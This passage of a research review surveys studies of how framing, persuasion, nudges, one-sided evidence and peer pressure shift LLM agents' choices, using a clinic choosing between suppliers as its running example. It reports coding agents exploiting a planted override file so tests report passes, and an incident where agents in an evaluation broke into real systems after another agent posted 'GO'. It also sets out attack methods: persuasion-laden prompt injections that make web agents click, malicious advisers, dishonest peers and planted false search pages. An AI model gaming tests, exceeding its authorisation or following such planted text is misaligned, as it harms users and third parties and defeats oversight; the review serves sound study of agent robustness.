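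Disputes with less consistent verdicts flipped more often when the researchers edited them. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. The main text reports a stricter test, which calculates entropy (the measure of inconsistency) from 14 of the runs and counts flips against the verdict from the remaining one, so that a single odd verdict cannot inflate both measures. Those correlations range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so between 5 and 24 per cent of the variation in flip rates is associated with entropy.

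Entropy leaves a lot unexplained, but the difference in risk is large enough to matter. In the fitted model, the chance of a flip is 15 to 25 per cent when entropy is about 0.05 and 35 to 55 per cent when it is 0.4. GPT-4.1's correlation may be weak partly because its verdicts rarely varied, with an average entropy of only 0.043.

The same study found a similar pattern in the written reasoning of three reasoning models. Their verdicts agreed across the three question formats 37.9 per cent of the time when they rechecked their conclusions under every format, and 76.2 per cent of the time when they never rechecked. When one model rechecked its conclusion about a dispute, the others usually did too, which suggests that some disputes are close for most models.

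Background noise accounts for some of the correlation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gives an idea of how much, though it studies a language model that judges which of two answers is better, a task that involves quality and not a conflict of values. When the researchers reran the judge with the same instructions, 43.4 per cent of outcomes changed for prompts with a margin of zero, compared with 4.3 and 5.5 per cent at the two highest margins. Changing the instructions also had the most effect near ties. The background rate to subtract from a flip rate therefore depends on the margin.

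### How far text can move the boundary

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about images, then repeated each question with an unrelated passage added. They measured the margin directly, as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Answers flipped most often when this margin was small.

The passages also moved the margins in a regular way. If m₀ is the margin without the passage and m_c is the margin with it, then

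m_c ≈ a·m₀ + b.

When LLaVA-1.5 7B was tested on whether particular objects appear in a picture, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The irrelevant text nearly halved the model's existing preference and also pushed the answer towards "no". The model therefore kept a "yes" answer only if m₀ was above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, meaning "yes" had to start out nearly seven times as likely as "no". This boundary corresponds to the tipping weight in the clinic example.

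The text had more influence when the prompt introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL 7B changed 4.3 per cent of its answers when the passage followed the question without this label, and 42.0 per cent with it. Wang and colleagues found that the label made *a* smaller, so the model's original preference counted for less. Supplier A's document has an advantage here because it really is relevant to the order. But these questions had right answers, and nobody wrote the passages to steer the model toward a target answer, so the percentages do not apply to a choice between values.

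### When the margin is a poor guide

The pattern across models differs from the pattern across cases within one model. Of the four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent and DeepSeek the least, yet the sentences meant to persuade changed 12.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 10.6 per cent of DeepSeek's. A clinic therefore could not choose a safe agent just by asking each model the same question several times.

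A model with no overall preference may still be easier to push one way than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. In one test, the models chose which of two groups of people they would save from death. The researchers then added a short cue favouring one group and, separately, a matching cue favouring the other.

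In this test, 44 per cent of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue moved significantly further in one direction than the other. The figure was 39 per cent on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. How strongly a model leaned without a cue accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in this imbalance.

Some cues also backfired. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7 per cent in the life-saving test and 10.5 per cent on BBQ went against the cue. The weighting model is consistent with this only if a cue changes the weights in a way its sender did not intend, so it cannot be used to predict which cues will backfire.

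These results are weaker evidence against the margin prediction than they first appear. Blandfort and colleagues called a condition neutral if the model chose each group about half the time, averaged over many combinations of group sizes. A model that always saved the larger group would count as neutral, even if it were very sure of nearly every choice. The results suggest that a model's average behaviour is a poor guide to its vulnerability, but they do not show that individual close decisions are hard to flip.

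The same study includes a test closer to the clinic's problem. DailyDilemmas consists of everyday choices between options that serve different values, and the cues in this test favoured a value instead of a group. They moved the choice rate by 12.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers simply reran the questions. Only 0.2 per cent of the significant effects backfired. This suggests that appealing to a value may be a fairly dependable way to shift a value tradeoff, at least when models state a choice rather than act on one.

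A strong enough frame may flip a decision even when it isn't close. In *Framing Matters*, 96 per cent of Mistral's flips under value-tinted narration came with a large shift in its answer probabilities, as did 77 per cent of Qwen's. The paper's tables give two different shares for Llama, 52 and 76 per cent. The paper also defines the shift in two ways, so the threshold for "large" is either 15 or 30 percentage points. Most of the flips involved more than a slight change in probability, but a large shift can start from a near tie, so these figures do not show how many firm decisions flipped.

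The framing also affected many of the decisions that held. In 11.0 per cent of Mistral's cases and 17.9 per cent of Qwen's, it shifted the probabilities substantially without changing the choice. If supplier A's document had that effect on the clinic's agent, the agent would still order from supplier B, and a test that counted only flips would miss the influence. A second document favouring supplier A might then change the order.

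### What happens inside the model

The *Framing Matters* team also looked for traces of framing inside Llama, Mistral and Qwen, using a technique called the logit lens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers known as the hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix W converts the hidden state *h* into a score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model could produce next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

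ℓ(h) = W·h

The result is a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

The team applied the lens at the point where the model gives its decision. They measured how far the originally chosen option led its rival in the framed version, then subtracted its lead in the original version. If the lead falls from 3 to 1, the change is −2, and the framing has weakened the choice without reversing it. They then compared this change in cases that flipped and cases that held.

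The two groups were similar in the early layers and separated in the middle-to-final layers, most sharply in the last few. Under value-tinted narration, small differences appeared from the middle layers onward. The team concludes that framing takes effect late, close to the decision.

Late separation is weak evidence for that conclusion. A flip is a change in the final answer, so flipped and held cases must differ by the last layer, wherever the change began. The similarity in early layers is more informative, but those layers may already carry the effect in a form that the output matrix does not decode. The direction of the separation is also puzzling, because the rival option takes the lead in a flip, so the difference should be lower in flipped cases than in held ones. Mistral mostly shows this pattern under temporal wording, but in Llama and Qwen the cases separate in both directions.

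The lens also shows which tokens gain most from the framing. Temporal wording, which gave the rejected option short-term effects, raised "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral. In Llama it raised "Out" and "OUT", which the team connects with outcomes. The team interprets these tokens as a sign that the wording activates a sense of urgency. But the rewriting instructions suggested words such as "immediately", so the tokens may reflect the prompt's own wording.

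Vivid wording made "tie" and "tied" more prominent in Llama, which the team interprets as ambivalence. But the prompt allowed "tie" as an answer, so this may mean only that the answer became somewhat more likely.

Value-tinted narration flipped the most decisions. For this framing, the lens produced word fragments and tokens from several languages, with no clear theme. The team suggests that the framing reorganises the model's values across many directions in the hidden state. However, the lens would also produce this output if it were poorly suited to this kind of framing.

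Even a clear signal would show only that the hidden state changes when a decision flips. The urgency tokens could be a by-product, while something else in the network changes the answer. To find a cause, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on factual multiple-choice questions. It uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The researchers kept only cases where the chosen answer led by at least 0.10 in probability both before and after persuasion, because small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the selected answer when two options were nearly tied.

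*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studies something closer to value tradeoffs. It reports experiments with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden state. When the model judged plain moral scenarios, adding the vectors shifted its preferences much as extra written context did. In scenarios that already included the extra context, the researchers could use the vectors to control how strongly it affected the judgment. Both effects held for context about consequences, emotions and relationships. These experiments give better evidence of a cause than the logit lens does, because the researchers changed the hidden state themselves. They still do not establish that a persuasive document changes a decision in the same way, or that the model has anything like a separate weight for each value.

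## Which persuasive wording moves an agent, and which does not?

Besides rewording a choice, a supplier hoping for an order might use its document to mention satisfied customers, quote an expert or warn that stocks are low. Most of the experiments so far asked a model only for a verdict, but other research groups have tested persuasive text on agents that compare products, browse websites, rule on refunds or merge code.

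### Product pages and buying guides

When someone asks an agent for the best magnesium supplement, its answer depends partly on comparison articles it finds on the web. FramingBench, which Alhamoud presented in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether the editorial tricks in such articles also work on agents. It applies 19 influence techniques from communication and advertising research to articles in 10 consumer domains, without changing the product specifications. All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Sonnet, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76 per cent of cases.

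This is close to what supplier A would do, because someone picks the target in advance and changes only the presentation. However, the models only ranked products and did not buy them, and the task involved no conflict of values. The 76 per cent is the attack success rate for the best of 19 techniques, and it may include products that would have come first anyway. With five evenly matched products, a neutral article would put the chosen one first about 20 per cent of the time. The abstract does not name the strongest technique or rank the others, so the best clues about which wording matters come from other studies of shopping.

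*Bias Beware* (2025) tested product descriptions edited to exploit known human biases. Signs of popularity, or social proof, consistently led models to recommend a product more often and rank it higher. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) comes closer to measuring action because it observed which products 17 models chose. Its software altered web pages before the agent saw them, adding appeals to authority, social proof, scarcity, negative framing or incentives. According to a summary by the MIT Media Lab, these nudges consistently shifted the agents' choices, even between otherwise identical products, and people were far less sensitive to them.

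Identical products are an extreme case of a narrow decision margin, and the shopper loses nothing when a nudge decides between them. According to the same summary, agents treated a shopper's stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule, which is better news for the clinic.

Some promotional labels backfire. In the mock marketplace of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents favoured products with an endorsement but penalised those with a "sponsored" tag, which discloses that the seller paid for the promotion. Agents can evidently give less weight to a source when a label shows it has a stake in the sale, although endorsements can come from such sources too.

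*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tests two styles of promotional text, one written as reasoning about the product and the other as a customer review, on GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. The target was always a product at the end of the search results, which almost never reached the top places without such text. Either style put it first in roughly 80 per cent of cases. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 responded more to reviews. Reviews did especially well for clothing and beauty products, and reasoning for electronics and tools.

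The models had mostly followed the order of the search results, which was easy to override because it is a poor reason to prefer a product. The added text also gave the models new material, so the result does not isolate the effect of framing. It does suggest that the clinic's choice of model matters to supplier A.

### Persuasion that asks for a click

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. For example, an agent might have to look up a calendar event whose address the researchers had replaced with text urging it to press a button or follow a link that led to a pornographic site. The attack counted as successful if the agent clicked.

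Each text combined one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five methods borrowed from jailbreaks, such as role-play. The team tried each of the 35 resulting texts on 18 tasks with six models released in 2025. GPT-5 clicked in 13 per cent of runs, Llama 4 Maverick in 17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20, GPT-OSS-120B in 27, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30 and DeepSeek-R1 in 43. Llama's low figure may not reflect resistance, because the model completed only 22 per cent of the tasks without an attack.

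Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successful attacks. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted to success rates.

| Principle | What the text appeals to | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Other people have done this | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | This fits what you have already done | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | You owe something in return | 134 | 25% |
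| Scarcity | The chance will soon be gone | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | Someone in charge requires this | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | The sender is friendly or similar to you | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | We belong to the same group | 99 | 18% |

The gap between social proof and unity is probably real, but differences of a point or two are small enough to be noise. The most effective appeals also varied by model. Social proof and consistency worked best on GPT-5, authority on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and reciprocity on Gemini.

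These texts are indirect prompt injections with persuasion added. Every version included persuasion, so the results can rank the seven principles but cannot show that any of them worked better than a bare instruction to click.

Features that have little to do with persuasion mattered more. In a controlled comparison on the email site, the same 35 texts worked 46 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when they used a button and 6 per cent when they used a link. For Gemini, the figures were 66 and 9 per cent. On the copy of LinkedIn, the user wanted to know whether a candidate could work in the EU, which candidates usually state in their profile's "About" section. Text planted there worked on three open models more than half the time, while text in a random post worked at most 4 per cent of the time. The clinic's agent will likewise look for an answer in Supplier A's document.

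Agents also clicked more often when the wording matched their task. Changing at most a fifth of the text to mention the event or order raised the number of clicks out of 210 from 7 to 39 on the calendar and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery site. The paper says it tested the two most vulnerable tasks, but that is hard to reconcile with their starting rates of 3 and 7 per cent, when the average over all tasks was 25 per cent. The effect may therefore be smaller or larger on other tasks.

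Texts that fooled GPT-5 also fooled the other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, but texts that fooled DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who first tests texts on a local substitute model would do best to pick one that is hard to persuade.

### A bad adviser

The persuader in *Under the Influence*, by Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), had more advantages than supplier A. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the same information as the agent, plus the right answer, and wrote a new message at every step. The agent's instructions described these messages as suggestions from an external adviser. A helpful adviser argued for the best option, while a malicious one tried to steer the agent away from it or towards the worst.

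The agents had to find a safe copy of a pirated video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses (four cases), pick the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam (ten cases), or choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security hole (ten cases). The models are among the newest in any of these studies: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

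On their own, the models had average success rates between 67 and 74 per cent. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Gemini's success rate fell the least under malicious advice, by 27.8 points, and DeepSeek's fell the most, by 48.3. Models that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting malicious advice.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as the model. When given bad advice, agents lost 50.0 points in web browsing, 46.1 in shopping and 25.8 in code. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in browsing but only 10 in code, though the browsing figure is rough because it comes from four cases. Part of the gap may be because an agent can check a code change by reading it, while a listing contains little that would prove a seller honest.

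Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (best possible). Bad suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54. The team concludes that the agents could tell good advice from bad but trusted the adviser too readily. This is plausible, but averages over all the advice don't show that agents gave low ratings to the particular suggestions they went on to follow. Asking for ratings may also have led the agents to check advice they would otherwise not have checked.

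These experiments measured decisions with a right answer, and the adviser was free to mislead about the facts. *Under the Influence* also describes a real incident closer to a value tradeoff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent at first reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

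The message's effect is uncertain because nobody can rerun that evening without it. Judging by the agent's reasoning, the message worked more by appearing to permit the attack than by making it attractive.

### An appeal after the decision

A complaint may arrive after the clinic's agent has already rejected supplier A. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a similar position, after the agents had moderated a forum or handled fraud and refund cases for an online shop. The researchers sent a deceptive appeal, such as a guilty user's protest against a ban, if the agent had decided correctly, and an appeal with genuine evidence if it had decided wrongly.

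GPT-5.1 overturned 60 per cent of its correct decisions after a deceptive appeal, and a Gemini model overturned 52 per cent. Two Qwen models more often stopped halfway, apologising or starting to reverse the decision without finishing. The larger Qwen model made a full correction after 11.1 per cent of genuine appeals, and the other three models never did. In some cases the smaller Qwen model admitted the mistake in writing but didn't lift the ban or issue the refund.

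Sakib and colleagues describe the agents as easy to deceive and hard to correct, but the deceptive and genuine appeals differed in more than honesty. The researchers had built many tasks so that the visible evidence suggested the wrong choice and the decisive evidence was on another page. A deceptive appeal could therefore agree with what the agent saw, while a genuine one often had to persuade the agent despite it.

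The appeal also arrived as a new message from the user, whereas a complaint from Supplier A would normally arrive in an inbox. Agents give user messages more authority than web pages, so an agent could have read the protest as a sign that the user wanted a different outcome. The researchers did not send a neutral message asking the agent to look again, and such a message might have overturned some correct decisions by itself.

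### Outvoted by peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one model the opinions of five others and asked it for a final answer. They secretly instructed between zero and five of these peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The models were older and mostly small, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Qwen2.5. The models only answered questions with known solutions, so no values were in conflict.

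Most of the models withstood one or two dishonest peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. Dishonest peers did more damage when they ran on a more capable model, and a single one did more damage when it wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence. Appeals to credibility or logic could also make a peer more persuasive, depending on the model and the task.

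Following the majority is sensible if the peers are honest. Suppose each peer independently gets a ten-option question right 60 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, so that it gives any particular wrong answer about 4.4 per cent of the time. If three peers give one answer and two give another, the odds favour the majority by 0.6/0.044, or about 13.5 to 1. An equally reliable agent that favoured the minority answer would count as one more vote, so the two answers would be equally likely if three peers opposed it, and it should switch if four did. The models were wrong to treat the peers as independent and honest, because an attacker had removed both conditions.

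Social proof in a shop works much the same way. A thousand real buyers are good evidence for a product, but a supplier can write any number of its own reviews.

### Framings that had no measurable effect

Much ordinary persuasion fails, and a trial with coding agents found the widest range of failures. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) asked agents to write a short function, such as one that sorts a list, and to report how many of five tests it passed. The testing program had a planted weakness. If it found a particular hidden override file, it reported five out of five whatever the agent had written.

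Every agent's system prompt included an instruction to respect all rules and access policies. Mouzouni varied one other sentence in the prompt, testing 37 versions of it, usually with 50 trials per version on each model. The paper covers about 10,000 trials on seven models, five of which received all 37 versions.

Claude Sonnet 4 never tried to use the override file when it was promised a bonus, threatened with dismissal, told about a public leaderboard or given a deadline. Moral licensing, which presents the forbidden act as virtuous, was barely more effective. Claude tried the override in 2 per cent of trials when told that the work would improve security, and never when the prompt mentioned responsible disclosure or helping the team. Calling the agent a genius had no effect, and telling it that nothing in the test environment would persist had an effect in only one trial.

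The other models also stayed near zero under these framings. GPT-5-mini reached 8 per cent with the sentence about improving security, but its rate varied between 0 and 4 per cent even without encouragement.

A few sentences did have an effect, and most changed what the task seemed to be. The table shows the share of trials that counted as exploitation. Ranges come from repeated runs.

| What the sentence conveyed | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
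|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is a puzzle that may contain hidden clues | 38–40% | 20% | 8–10% | 0% | 0% |
| The task is a hacking contest with something to find | 32–34% | 8–10% | 10–14% | 14% | 0% |
| The agent should check hidden files | 18% | 13% | 6–12% | 4–10% | 0% |
| Other people have found shortcuts | 10–16% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The puzzle and contest sentences, and one about hidden easter eggs, still have a significant effect on Claude after a correction for the number of sentences tested. The instruction to check hidden files raised the rate on four of the five models, but its effect is not significant on any single model after the correction, so Mouzouni treats that result as exploratory.

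According to Mouzouni, the agent concludes that hunting for hidden files is the job, rather than deciding to break the rules. Two further comparisons support this. Telling Claude to list every file on the system led to no exploitation, even though it then saw the hidden files. When the prompt described the task as a coding competition, where success means writing better code, the exploitation rate was 4 per cent, a tenth of the rate for the puzzle.

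The failures are good evidence against large effects but weak evidence against small ones. A result of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 per cent, and Mouzouni estimates that a trial of this size would detect a true rate of 5 per cent only about 30 per cent of the time. The measure also counts any command containing a word such as "override" or "bypass", so it includes looking for the backdoor as well as using it.

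Bonuses and threats may have had no effect simply because sorting a list is easy. GPT-4.1 solved the programming task every time, and an agent that can earn full marks honestly gains nothing from cheating, however large the bonus. In the terms of the clinic example, the decision margin was wide, and these framings added weight to a goal that the honest option already satisfied. The same incentives might matter on a task that the agent could not finish within the rules.

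### Which techniques work across studies

Of the classic persuasion techniques, social proof has the most consistent record. It raised product recommendations in *Bias Beware*, was the most effective technique against web agents in the study by Korgul and colleagues, and was the only one that made much difference to a coding agent. A majority of dishonest peers is a more forceful form of social proof. But social proof had no effect on several of the coding agents, and in the Reddit disputes a sentence about other people's disapproval shifted blame only slightly.

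Text that changes what the agent believes its task is, or what it believes it is allowed to do, had the biggest effect on coding agents. The Hugging Face message fits this pattern. The improvement that web attackers got from mentioning the agent's own task fits more loosely, because the mention makes a click look like a step in that task. Such text may not work for supplier A, however, because Mouzouni placed the puzzle sentence in the system prompt, which the clinic writes, and an agent may not accept a new definition of its job from a brochure.

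Detailed arguments about the specific case are also effective. The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' study tailored each message to the agent's situation, and dishonest peers gained from writing at length. These arguments are harder to classify as framing because they add factual claims as well as emphasis.

Scarcity, deadlines and incentives shifted agents' choices between products in a shop but had no effect on coding agents. The simplest explanation is that a small push can change a choice between similar products, but not when a coding agent has an easy honest solution. Scarcity was about average in effectiveness among the web attacks, but those had no persuasion-free version for comparison.

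### From products and errors to values

None of these experiments recorded what an agent did when it read persuasive text and had to choose between two values that its principal had not ranked. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* comes somewhat closer than the rest because it covers job recruitment and paper review as well as shopping. It reports that biases easily sway agents' recommendations in all three areas, though these are recommendations rather than actions.

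Value tradeoffs may be easier to steer than these tasks. A coding agent can read the code, and a moderator can look up a user's history, but an agent cannot look up how many treated patients an improvement in working conditions is worth. It therefore has nothing to check supplier A's opinion against. Value tradeoffs can also be close, like choices between near-identical products. In the everyday dilemmas that Blandfort and colleagues tested, short cues in favour of a value shifted stated choices fairly dependably.

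The percentages themselves should not carry over to the clinic's choice, though. Much of the damage in the adviser and peer experiments came from arguments for wrong answers, and supplier A's document may contain nothing false. The web attacks asked for a click unrelated to the user's goal, while an order with supplier A is one of the two outcomes the clinic expects. A conspicuous attack that pushes an agent toward an unrelated action could be easier or harder than a subtle one that influences a choice the agent has to make anyway.

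The shopping results also suggest that the principal's instructions matter a great deal. If agents treat "tight budget" almost as a hard rule, they may do the same with an instruction that no saving justifies a supplier with poor labour conditions. Supplier A's talk of patients would then have little influence. It can influence the agent most when the clinic has only asked for a good supplier and left the agent to decide what "good" means.

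## Can an attacker steer by choosing what the agent sees?

Even if supplier A's document is as plain as a price list, the agent's choice may depend on which other documents it reads, which supplier is listed first and which website carries the offer. Supplier A can influence some of this, but search engines and marketplaces control much more.

### One-sided evidence

*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tests selective evidence with short arguments about remote work. Some arguments favour the office, for example because people solve problems more easily when they sit near each other, while others favour working from home, such as that it fits better with the rest of life. The agent reads a selection of these arguments and then makes decisions for a company. The decisions involve a value tradeoff between collaboration and employees'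 freedom, but the agent only states its choice.

In one experiment, Usman drew the items from a pool in which the two sides matched on topic, length and strength of opinion. One-sided selection from this pool changed 34 of 50 decisions by Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024. Putting the same items in a different order had no significant effect, so the changes are not just noise from rearranged text. Gemma 4, a newer open model, did not change its decisions.

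Usman added this experiment in response to reviewers. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that some ranking systems steer some models. A ranking system decides both which items an agent sees and their order, so either could have caused the effect. The items on the two sides might also have differed in topic, length, repetition, forcefulness, or which model wrote them. The new experiment holds all of these constant, and the October revision attributes the shift to the selection of items, not their order. The revision makes no universal claim about agents, and it treats a "default-direction law" about how steering relates to a model's default choice as unconfirmed.

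Seven other open models, most with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each made six decisions, choosing between an office-centred, a hybrid and a remote option. Usman compared each model's decisions after a dossier of pro-office arguments with those after a pro-remote dossier. The table counts a move from hybrid to remote as 1, so the largest possible gap, between office-centred and remote, is 2. The GPT-5.6 figures come from a separate study of three versions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Each figure averages the six effects published for that version.

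| Agent | Average gap between the two dossiers |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 1.02 |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.83 |
| Granite 4 | 0.82 |
| Apertus | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 |
| LFM2.5 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.04 |

None of the 18 individual effects for GPT-5.6 is significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two largest, 0.40 of a step for both Sol and Luna, are on how much attendance should count in performance reviews. Both confidence intervals exclude zero before the correction, so a small real effect on that question is plausible. Oddly, five documents moved these agents further than 45 did, by about half a step on average. Perhaps a long run of one-sided arguments makes the slant easier to notice, but the study did not test this. It also tested complete products, so it cannot show whether the resistance comes from the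 model or from the software and instructions around it.

Whoever selected these documents controlled the whole dossier, whereas Supplier A normally contributes one document among several, and an independent inspection report might cancel much of its effect. The documents were also opinions written by a language model, and nobody checked whether people find the two sides equally persuasive. An opinion about office life is much weaker evidence than a factory inspection. Readers who knew that someone had picked 45 opinions for their slant should hardly change their view, yet most of the open models shifted, even when warned that the selection might be biased.

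Even a balanced dossier moved the open models' decisions by 0.12 to 0.48 of a step from what they chose with no documents. A test of supplier A's influence should therefore compare its dossier with a balanced one, because comparing it with having no dossier would also include the effect of having something to read.

### Defaults, suggestions and cheap information

Agents partly decide how much to read before they choose, and a page's layout can affect that decision. A nudge is a layout feature that steers a choice without removing any options. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) adapted a game that psychologists had used to test nudges on people. The details here come from the preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh 2025).

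The player sees a table of baskets. Each basket contains between 0 and 10 of each prize, and the table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides the numbers. The player can pay to uncover a number, usually 2 points a time, and then picks a basket. If *p*ⱼ is the value of prize *j* and *b*ⱼ is how many of that prize the basket contains, the basket pays

r = Σ *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ,

and the player loses whatever it spent on uncovering numbers. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the clinic example, except that the rules of the game fix the weights. A nudge can therefore affect only what the player finds out and how it uses it.

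The researchers tried several nudges. A default gives the player a particular basket unless the player declines it. Highlighting lets the player uncover the numbers for one prize at 1 point instead of 3. A suggestion recommends a basket and reveals its highest number. In one example, the suggested basket has eight of a prize worth 19 points. Following the suggestion is sensible, because the basket is worth at least 152 points and a random choice earns 150 on average. But the program always reveals the suggested basket's highest number, just as supplier A forwards only the inspections it passed, so the player should discount what it sees.

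Cherep and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared them with the human players. The table shows estimated earnings with and without a default for people and four of the models. Perfect play earns about 184 points.

| Player | Without a default | With a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
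| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

When offered a default, the four models earned the same amount to two decimal places, presumably because all four accepted it every time. Accepting worked well because the default was the basket with the most prizes, which is usually a good one. People were a little more willing to decline it and earned slightly less.

A seller would choose the default that benefits it most. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the models also followed nudges towards bad baskets, and their scores fell. Average scores can therefore hide the problem, because an agent that accepts whatever it is offered looks competent as long as the offers are good.

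The journal version concludes that cues that shift people's choices slightly have larger effects on models. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not reliably help. Recent reasoning models sometimes came close to human sensitivity, but they used a lot of computing power. The study measured actions, but only in a game with no attacker and no conflict of values.

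For the clinic, the nearest equivalent of a default is a marketplace that preselects supplier A. The equivalent of highlighting is a site that puts supplier A's patient figures on the front page and its labour record behind a login. People may find such changes hard to spot. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the choice noticeably worse for humans, and they propose a way to measure it in product listings.

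### Which option comes first

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. In each story, someone violates a different moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or the duty not to hurt people physically. The models judged six sets of stories of decreasing severity, then judged them again with the order of each pair reversed.

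In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set, the reversal changed how the model ranked the principles, or whether and how its choices failed to form a ranking. That count overstates how often individual choices flip, because seven principles make 21 pairs and reversing one pair can be enough to change the ranking. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok put physical harm at the top of its list of wrongs before the reversal and second from the bottom after it.

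GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. It was also the most decisive, following a single ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in half of its 12 runs. No other model did so more than once. This fits the earlier finding that close decisions flip most, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

These results don't necessarily contradict the null result for order in Usman's experiment, which reordered the arguments that the agent read before deciding, whereas Wasson and colleagues reordered the options. The pure-order test also covered very few models. Wasson and colleagues took each choice from the probabilities of the model's first output token, with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons first may answer differently. An agent that compares two suppliers in a written report is less exposed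 to this weakness.

Order can matter in a second way when an agent compares more than two options. In 24 of the 60 runs, no single ranking fitted the model's choices, even loosely. Its preferences were circular, as when an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A. Whoever chooses which pair the agent compares first can decide the winner. If the agent starts with B and C, B wins but then loses to A. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C. Such an attack would need no persuasive wording, though Wasson and colleagues did not test it.

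### A true claim and a false search result

Supplier A could also influence what the agent searches for. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with an accurate product listing, which mentions that the product is free of a certain substance. The substance does not exist, so the agent has no information about it and may search the web. The search returns pages planted by the attacker that link the substance to dementia or some other harm. The agent then favours the product listed as free of it. The pages can also warn that products without such a declaration may contain the substance, which casts suspicion on every competitor.

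Davidson and colleagues call this an on-policy attack because the agent does what its developers intend. It looks up an unfamiliar term, protects the user from a reported danger and gives a clear recommendation. The listing contains no false statements and no instructions for the agent.

The researchers tested the steps separately and planted nothing on the live web. They drew listings from four datasets: beauty products, food supplements, job postings and holiday rentals in Amsterdam. An agent ranked seven listings, one of which contained the true claim, and the researchers recorded how often that listing finished in the top two, which would happen 29 per cent of the time by chance. In the main test, a simulated search returned a false research summary. The researchers ran 250 such trials per dataset on each of eight models from four companies.

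The table gives the average top-two rate across the models when the target was in the middle of the list.

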